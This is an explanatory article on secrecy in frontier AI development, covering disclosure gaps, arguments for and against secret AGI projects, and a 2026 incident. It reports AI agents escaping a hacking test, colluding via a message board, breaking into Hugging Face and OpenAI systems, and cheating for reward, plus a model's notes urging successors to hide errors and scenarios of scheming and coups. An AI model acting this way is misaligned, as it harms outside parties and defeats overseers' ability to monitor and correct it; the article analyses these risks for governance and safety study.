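# Secret Development of Advanced AI: Secrecy, Leaks and Several AGI Projects at Once

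## What AI developers keep secret, and from whom

Secret development of advanced AI means building highly capable AI systems without telling outsiders that the systems exist, what they can do or how they work. These systems are general-purpose models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and can then handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering expert questions in science. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. Several frontier developers say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as the best humans at essentially all cognitive work.

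All of these developers keep some things secret, and much of this is ordinary commercial practice. The law requires them to disclose fairly little, so they largely decide what outsiders learn and when. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

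### What can be secret

The most basic secret is that a model or project exists. A training run starts long before anything goes on sale, and rivals would like to know about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that even describing which models are related could reveal a new run to competitors well before release.

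A company may also disclose that it has a model but keep secret what the model can do. OpenAI instead disclosed a capability in September 2026, when its post *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a model not yet released, had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Such an announcement warns defenders, but it also shows rivals what is possible.

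Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, data recipes and experimental results that let a developer reach a capability with less effort. Some are only measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published one such measurement, the log-perplexity of the company's models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics,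 wants an AI speed limit* noted. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, although the figures don't reveal how to reach the same results.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who steals the weights immediately gets one finished model without paying to train it. A thief who steals algorithmic secrets, the methods used to build models, must still train a model before he has anything to run, but those methods can make every later model cheaper to build.

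Developers also hold safety findings and records of incidents. OpenAI did publish one such finding, which UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Some incidents have a victim outside the company, who can report them. When agents made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, they hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. An incident that stays within the company's own machines may have no outside witness, which leaves the public dependent on the company's account. It is hard to decide which safety information to keep secret, because other developers could use a finding to fix the same fault, while a detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker get round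 it.

### From whom

Companies keep their methods and plans secret mainly from rivals. Foreign states may want this information for their own developers, and they may also want the model weights.

It is less clear what developers keep secret from their own governments. California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what a developer must disclose about models used inside the company. Companies sometimes show officials more than they show anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers (programs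 that screen for dangerous requests or answers), then used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen the classifiers.

The public usually gets the least information from AI developers. Charnock and colleagues would keep it that way, but deliberately. Developers would give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

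A developer can also keep secrets from its own employees through compartmentalisation, which means giving each project member only the information their task requires. This limits what one dishonest employee can steal, and companies have reason to worry about such theft. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190*, an October 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Compartmentalisation also reduces the number of people who can notice that something is wrong. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends tiers of staff access to the most advanced internal models, possibly with security clearances.

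Charnock and colleagues add that developers may have reason to keep information from the models themselves, which no earlier industry had to consider. A model with goals its developers did not intend might use published details of its safeguards to evade them.

A developer can also share secrets with a few chosen outsiders, including customers. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI will let them see relevant code, data and training results and question partly trained versions of models. It may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because the material is unflattering, and it chooses which employees the evaluators may speak to. According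 to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, a Chinese account of a TIME magazine report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed Astra to a group of important business customers in early August 2026, weeks before its release.

The question "is it secret?" therefore has no single answer. The table sets out three arrangements from 2026 and one hypothetical theft.

| Information | Who has it | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
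| What Astra did in the demonstration of early August 2026 | OpenAI's staff and the invited customers | Everyone else, until the press reported it |
| Details of internal models in a confidential report | The developer and the regulator | Rivals and the public |
| Training results that OpenAI opens to Apollo's evaluators | OpenAI and six outsiders | Rivals and most of the public |
| Weights that a foreign state copies without detection | The developer and the foreign state | The public, other rivals and the developer's own government |

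In the last row, the party the developer most wanted to exclude now has the model, but the developer still believes the model is secret. The developer's government and the public know no more than before.

### From training to release

The developer of a frontier model first trains it to predict what comes next in a vast collection of data, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards for success. Along the way, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions, called checkpoints.

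Developers can also keep secret their internal deployment of a model, meaning its use inside the company that made it. Stix and colleagues count only systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is more useful for questions of secrecy because a company can sell a model openly and still not disclose what the model does in its own laboratories. The internal version may also have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one on sale.

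Development and internal use overlap. Anthropic said that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. Until recently, external evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo worries that a misaligned model could meanwhile start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

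Developers release models gradually. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October before outsiders could use it, a habit Mowshowitz complained about in *AI #192*. Some models never come out. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

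The disclosure gap is the time between a developer first having a capability and the public learning of it, which need not happen on the day of release. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that OpenAI officials said on 1 September that Astra had proved significantly more capable in internal tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most advanced public model. Customers had to wait at least two more days to try Astra. The public also knew about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never publicly released.

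The start of the gap is harder to date than the end, because abilities emerge during training and the developer finds them only if it looks for them. Pachocki expects new ones to appear as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but he says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If it isn't, a capability could exist for some time before even the developer knew about it. Developers also don't have to close the gap on any schedule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that insiders said in November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones.

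### The frontier developers in December 2026

*OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a September 2026 news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, describes the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as the leading group. As of December, OpenAI's frontier model is GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the Opus and Fable lines, and Google makes Gemini. Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and SpaceX owns the developer of Grok.

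In China, the main developers include Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek. All of these are companies. A state project would also count as a frontier developer if its models were good enough, but outsiders might find that harder to judge.

### Why AGI raises the stakes

An AI model can do its most important work before its developer releases it, because it can do AI research. A secret consumer product, by contrast, has little effect on anyone until its maker sells it.

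Suppose a developer trains a model that can carry out experiments on AI systems as well as its own researchers can. It runs many copies in-house to write training code, test ideas and produce data. The developer uses the results to build a better model, which takes over the research and does it faster. If each round makes the next one shorter, this leads to an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The developer can do all of this without customers. Stix and colleagues argue that the developer furthest ahead may even have an incentive to limit outside access, because it can use its best model to extend its lead and may not want to offer competitors as much of that model. They think it likely that a growing number of systems will be used only inside the company, possibly without ever being released.

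The more AI speeds up research, the more progress a disclosure gap hides. At the ordinary pace, a three-month gap hides three months of progress. If AI made research four times as fast, the same gap would hide a year's worth, and regulators and rivals would be judging the developer by a model that was, in effect, a year old.

Pachocki has said that GPT-6.2 Astra can take a paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in OpenAI's own code and return the results, a job that used to take a human researcher a week. Anthropic reported that its staff became on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, though research as a whole does not become four times as fast, since experiments still have to wait for chips. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which describes Astra as the first model the company has deployed externally that meets its "High"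 threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

This is still well short of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's log-perplexity improved much faster in 2026 than before, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks a surge of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. Bengio and colleagues found it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

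Not everyone would recognise AGI if a developer had it. OpenAI defines the term as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than matching the best humans at nearly everything. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people might look back on Astra as the model that reached AGI. Altman said in August that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI, which means it would exist inside the company before any release. Days before Astra's release, he called AGI a very poorly defined term.

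People disagree about how much AGI development should be secret and how many projects there should be. Some believe secrecy protects the public by keeping dangerous models and methods away from thieves and rivals, while others believe that building AGI out of public view is itself dangerous. On the number of projects, some believe several are riskier than one because they race each other, while others believe several are safer because no single group then holds all the power. These are separate questions, since a single project could be fairly open and a dozen competing ones could all be closed.

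## The case for keeping advanced AI work secret

Much of the case for secrecy comes from people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous and want careful developers to reach it before careless ones. Ilya Sutskever made this argument in an email to his OpenAI co-founders in January 2016, a few weeks after they founded the organization (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He asked them to suppose that an AI system's abilities would rise very fast, in a "hard takeoff", and that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, he thought, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe system.

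OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during a legal fight with Musk, whose lawsuit had accused the company of becoming a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

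Sutskever's argument needs both of its premises. If AI's abilities rose slowly, other people would have time to notice an unsafe system and respond. If safe AI were no harder to build than unsafe AI, an unscrupulous developer would gain nothing by leaving the safety out. In the same email, Sutskever also said he thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

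### How publication helps a follower

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took openness to mean releasing source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. He argued that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

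A footnote in the paper uses a small model to show how much published ideas could help a lone researcher. Suppose an AI system requires *k* key ideas, and a researcher discovers each idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. If *k* is 10 and *p* is one half, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand. If other people have published nine of the ideas, the chance of finding the last one is one in two.

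With the same numbers, ten researchers who pool their ideas do far better, finding all ten ideas 99% of the time without using anyone else's publications. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic, but it suggests that secrecy hinders small groups most. Secrecy therefore helps if the danger is a reckless outsider, but much less if the rival is a large company or a state. It also favours groups that are already large. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many people feared a concentration of power over AGI.

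In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to express the value of keeping algorithmic secrets from a rival state in terms of chips. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, two years of unpublished progress are equivalent to having ten times as many chips, and four years to having a hundred times as many. He guessed that American export controls raised computing costs for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's methods could cancel out the controls. His estimate overstates the value of a secret if the rival can find the same methods itself.

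A rival can also learn just from hearing that an idea works. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how a company with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer, the design behind modern language models. If only one of the 50 works and the company tests them one by one, it needs about 25 tests on average, but only one if it has heard which idea worked. That test may also need little computing power, since Sutskever said that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips.

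Rivals learn less from an announcement that gives a result without the method, but they still learn that the search is worth funding, and the announcement may help them persuade investors. Bostrom cites a simple model in which teams that can see each other's capabilities race harder and are less likely to make AI safe, even if they learn nothing about design. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to worry about announcements for this reason, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway.

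### What a thief gets

A developer that sells access to a model can screen requests and answers on its own servers, suspend users and correct faults as it discovers them. Someone who steals the weights can run a private copy without these safeguards and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall that copy.

Aschenbrenner warned that a terrorist group or rogue state with stolen weights could do whatever it wanted, "circumventing any safety layers". He thought the theft of OpenAI's GPT-4 would matter little. He worried most about the theft, just before an intelligence explosion, of a model able to automate AI research. A country that had been far behind could then start an intelligence explosion of its own, and both sides would have to rush through it. Strong security might also help contain a model that its developer had failed to align, because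 barriers against theft can also prevent the model from escaping.

These arguments support guarding the weights, but they don't require a developer to hide the model's existence. A company could keep its weights in a data centre with no outside network connection and still tell everyone what the model can do.

### Spending a lead on safety

The fourth argument is that a lead gives a team time for safety work. Bostrom thought some of the work of controlling an AI system might be impossible until the rest of the system was highly developed. He imagined a team that needed six more months to design, install and test its controls after everything else worked. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this might lose the lead to a less careful competitor. Safety could also reduce performance. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a team with a comfortable lead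 could use it and stay ahead.

Suppose a project is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival. It can stop improving its model and spend up to 12 months on safety before the rival catches up. If a leak saves the rival 9 months of work, the lead shrinks to 3 months. The 6 months of work in Bostrom's example would have fit within the original lead, but would now take 3 months longer than the project has.

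| | Without the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | 12 months | 3 months |
| Time needed for the control work | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time left over | 6 months | None: 3 months short |

The leader doesn't have to stop completely. If it moves half of its effort to safety and progress slows in proportion, the 12-month lead lasts for 24 months. Safety work still gets the equivalent of 12 months of the whole project's effort, compared with 3 months after the leak.

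Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, while a lead of one or two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right". He would use the margin for an extra six months of alignment research, for defences against newly invented weapons, or just to let human decision-makers keep up.

Secrecy uses up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that strict security might slow American developers by 10%, arguing that keeping an edge at 90% speed is better than having no edge. In the example above, a 10% slowdown for one year shortens the lead by 1.2 months. The slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a nine-month leak by more than about 13 percentage points, but not if the security doesn't work or the rival would have learned little. A single company may still refuse because the slowdown helps its commercial competitors,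 so Aschenbrenner wanted all the American laboratories to accept it.

Secrecy gives the leader the option of spending the time on safety, but the leader may prefer to build a more capable model and extend its lead, as Stix and colleagues warned. Good intentions aren't much of a guarantee either. Bostrom remarked that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

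The leader must also know that it has a lead. If every project hides its progress, a team that is 12 months ahead may think it is only two months ahead and rush. In the model Bostrom cited, however, it is better for teams not to see each other's capabilities, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in practice.

People who favour secrecy differ on what would motivate developers to take precautions. Aschenbrenner mostly takes the motive for granted, since he expects a responsible American project to want precautions that a Chinese one might skip. Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, saw merit in staying out of the market until the research was finished, because competition forces difficult trade-offs. He also predicted, in his interview with Patel, that all AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems started to feel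 powerful. Bostrom would reduce the reward for winning, for example by having competitors own shares in one another, so that a team has less to lose by coming second.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a release partly for safety reasons, but holding back a release is easier than pausing the research. A firmer arrangement would be a rule, set in advance, that the developer must finish certain safety work before it trains a more capable model. Outsiders would have to see enough of the project to know whether the developer was following the rule. The argument for secrecy based on preserving a lead therefore seems to depend on some disclosure, at least to a regulator or a trusted inspector.

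### What to publish, and when

Bostrom didn't recommend secrecy across the board. He thought that the answer depended on what a developer was being open about.

| Subject of openness | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, risky close to advanced AI | Shared methods tighten the race |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can contribute work and independent views |
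| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may get worse |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | It builds trust and favours projects with widely attractive goals |

His view of openness also depended on the time frame. In the near term, he favoured almost any increase in openness because it spreads existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure about the medium term. Companies that can't profit from their ideas may invest less in research, but researchers who share results duplicate less of each other's work. In the long term, he mainly worried that openness would leave the leading developer unable to slow down.

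Whether advanced AI work should be kept secret also depends on people's values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, and openness might speed it up. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to put reducing existential risk first.

Much of what a developer publishes years before AGI would have spread by the final stage anyway. A project could therefore start out open and close later, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed in his email. Bostrom's objection to this plan was that if a project can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't prove that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Early openness would then give little assurance to people who support openness because they fear a monopoly.

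### Whether secrecy slows safety research

A closed project shuts out people who could help make its systems safe, as well as people who could make them more powerful. Bostrom considered whether these two effects cancel out, but suspected that secrecy might harm safety more. A developer soon finds out if a model is less capable than it hoped, but can hold a mistaken belief that a model is safe for much longer, and outsiders are more likely to challenge that belief.

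Strict security can also slow the insiders. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that defences strong enough to stop states would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Algorithmic secrets are especially hard to protect. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that they are found in code, documents, conversations and human expertise, so protecting them may mean restricting how colleagues talk to each other. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises Arthur Kantrowitz's broader argument from 1989 that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, even against an adversary, and that open societies will end up with better technology.

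The usual reply is to publish safety work selectively. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He wanted outside researchers to be able to contribute without seeing much sensitive information.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, adopted a much stricter policy in 2018, making its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI could also share a finding with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called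 the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research.

MIRI kept even safety research secret because it couldn't tell in advance which results would also make AI more capable. Soares compared safety results that are harmless to publish to interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. This keeps track of errors but doesn't make a computer any faster. He compared riskier results to probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Such a result might help someone build dangerous AI years later, and Soares thought it very difficult to know beforehand which kind a new idea would turn out to be.

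He also claimed that secrecy sped up MIRI's own research. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out. He acknowledged substantial drawbacks, including that MIRI would find it harder to recruit staff, raise money, get scientific feedback and work with outsiders. He still expected research to go faster overall, but his evidence was the researchers' own accounts, with no comparison group.

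Soares also thought outsiders would lose little, because MIRI's ideas were still half-formed and few people were using them. That argument is harder to make for a frontier company that has found a fault in a widely used model, because other developers may need to fix the same fault in their own models. Selective publication also lets the developer decide what is safe to publish, and the developer may have commercial reasons to withhold findings that others need.

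### Who has changed their mind

In 2018 MIRI said it was aiming only at research progress, not outreach. In 2021 and 2022 it was writing up many of its background views and discussing them with other people who worked on the dangers of AI. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI was putting far more time into writing up its thoughts and appearing in the media, and that it also planned to advise policymakers. This shift doesn't necessarily mean that MIRI now thinks its technical results are safe to publish, since an organization can campaign about the danger of a technology without revealing how to build it.

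In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that he now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", though he still saw merit in Safe Superintelligence's original plan. That plan was to go straight for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker systems on the way. The company had raised $3 billion by then, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) observed that outsiders knew little else about it. Sutskever argued that people find it hard to imagine powerful AI from an essay, and that even most people who work on AI can't do it: "You've got to be showing the thing." He expected governments and the public to want to act once they saw what it could do.

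He changed his mind about showing the world what AI can do, but his 2016 email was about sharing the science, and his view on that seems not to have changed. When his conversation with Patel turned to a machine learning principle he had opinions on, he said that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail.

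## The case against building AGI in secret

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that building AGI in secret is unsafe. He saw a good chance that someone would train AGI before the end of the decade.

### Kokotajlo's argument

He guessed that the disclosure gap at AI companies was typically three to nine months, and he expected leaders to wait longer once they had AGI. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and perhaps a government that might slow or stop them. The secret would also be easier to keep than earlier ones, because AGI could do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

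If a company built AGI in secret, only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do. Kokotajlo thought that a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning those systems, meaning giving them the goals their developers intended, and for checking whether this had worked.

An equally small group of company leaders and a few people from the US executive branch would read the reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Some of the decisions Kokotajlo listed are technical. For example, the developers might be able to retrain a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, but this would take time and money and make the system less capable. Other decisions are political, such as whether the AI should side with the company or the government if they disagree. If the AI reaches a conclusion that embarrasses the people in charge, they could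 retrain it until it stops stating that conclusion.

Kokotajlo expected a company building AGI in secret to tell the White House, even if its leaders were acting against everyone else's interests, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the president already knew and had agreed to help protect the project, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. But he couldn't judge the system's safety himself, and every outside expert he consulted could leak the secret.

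Under these conditions, Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system, more capable than people at nearly everything, whose developers believed it was aligned. Some alignment faults lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Developers can correct the others as they find them, but a single self-concealing fault could be catastrophic if the system already has wide permissions. If rushed development leaves ten faults, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being self-concealing, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

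Kokotajlo also guessed percentages for different kinds of misalignment. They add up to only 95%, and two of the labels don't appear in his list of types, so they add little to his general claim.

If the developers got the AI's goals right, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could tell the AI to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also worried about smaller temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up power, and could ask their AI how to avoid one.

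### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo had believed that openness would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. By 2025 he had decided that much of this race was happening anyway, and that a serious slowdown would require international coordination. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about an American company's AGI project whether or not the American public did, much as the Soviet Union had learned of the Manhattan Project. Secrecy would then mainly hide AGI from people who might object to how the company was handling it.

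He also decided that his idea of openness had been too simple. He now favoured a compromise in which the weights stay protected, but the public knows what the latest systems can do and outside scientists can study them.

He also used to think that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, which is close to Aschenbrenner's position. He now thinks the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power. He said he was not confident in these conclusions, and even less confident in any particular policy.

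### Dangers before release

In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. A company can end the last two risks if it stops using the model, but someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist. Many AI companies' safety policies at the time focused on testing a model before its public release, an approach that suits cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger their users.

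METR wanted developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before their staff began using it widely. It also thought the public had a right to know about the risks companies were imposing on people, partly because people can prepare for risks they know about. Someone who knows that AI can produce photorealistic images, for instance, can be suspicious of such images. METR conceded that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection.

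Stix and colleagues described two ways internal use could go badly wrong. In the first, a company tells an AI system to improve the company's AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Then ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. If it quietly gets round one of them and succeeds, its training rewards the behaviour, and over time it learns to gather resources and avoid oversight. Stix and colleagues call this scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. A scheming system could sabotage the safety research that might expose it.

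The developers would also have less time to notice. Stix and colleagues assumed, much as Aschenbrenner did, that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year. If AI researchers raised this to nine times a year, progress that now takes a year would take half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. This doubles the exponential rate of progress, though Stix and colleagues describe it as tripling the rate. Tripling the exponential rate would make algorithms 27 times as efficient each year, and a year's progress would take four months.

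Their second scenario could happen even with an aligned AI. If an intelligence explosion came almost entirely from better software, the company wouldn't have to build new data centres, so outsiders might see no sign of it. A few people could then control a huge AI workforce with abilities in cyberwarfare and intelligence analysis that traditionally belong to states.

Building AGI in secret could make a coup easier. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom might refuse or talk. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers using unrestricted access to their company's next model to carry out schemes that would otherwise need many human helpers. They might plan this from the start or drift into it.

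Someone with enough access could also write the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request, and tell it to serve their interests. Stix and colleagues cite reports that Grok 3 was once instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI seemingly confirmed the instruction. An employee who tampered with training data might make later models loyal to him. Forethought, a research organisation that has studied AI-enabled coups, calls this hidden allegiance a secret loyalty.

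Compartmentalisation wouldn't solve this problem, because it would also leave fewer colleagues to notice the misuse.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 joined the attack, apparently looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's technical report named as the main driver, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

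The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. OpenAI found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

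The public learned what had happened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The attack came from its own models, including one it had not released |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never planned to release |
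| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had worked together through a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, and about 700 agents took part |

OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

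The incident strongly supports METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It is weaker evidence against secrecy, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not secret and OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks during the test. Better isolation might have prevented the attack even if nobody outside the company knew about the prototype.

It also makes one step in Stix and colleagues' first scenario more plausible. During one training run at OpenAI, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke into the original, copied the answer and earned a reward.

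OpenAI may have had many more incidents than the public knew about. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had told investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the claim, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

### Would outsiders find what insiders miss?

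OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios reported that OpenAI later admitted some of these early signs could have led it to act sooner. The insiders had found the problem but misjudged how serious it was. Outsiders without a stake in finishing the test might have judged it differently, though there is no way to check.

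Outside investigators established a lot in a short time. A small team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had started with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately.

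However, OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. That period excluded the earlier warnings, which OpenAI itself disclosed. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with broad access to the models and their training data. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

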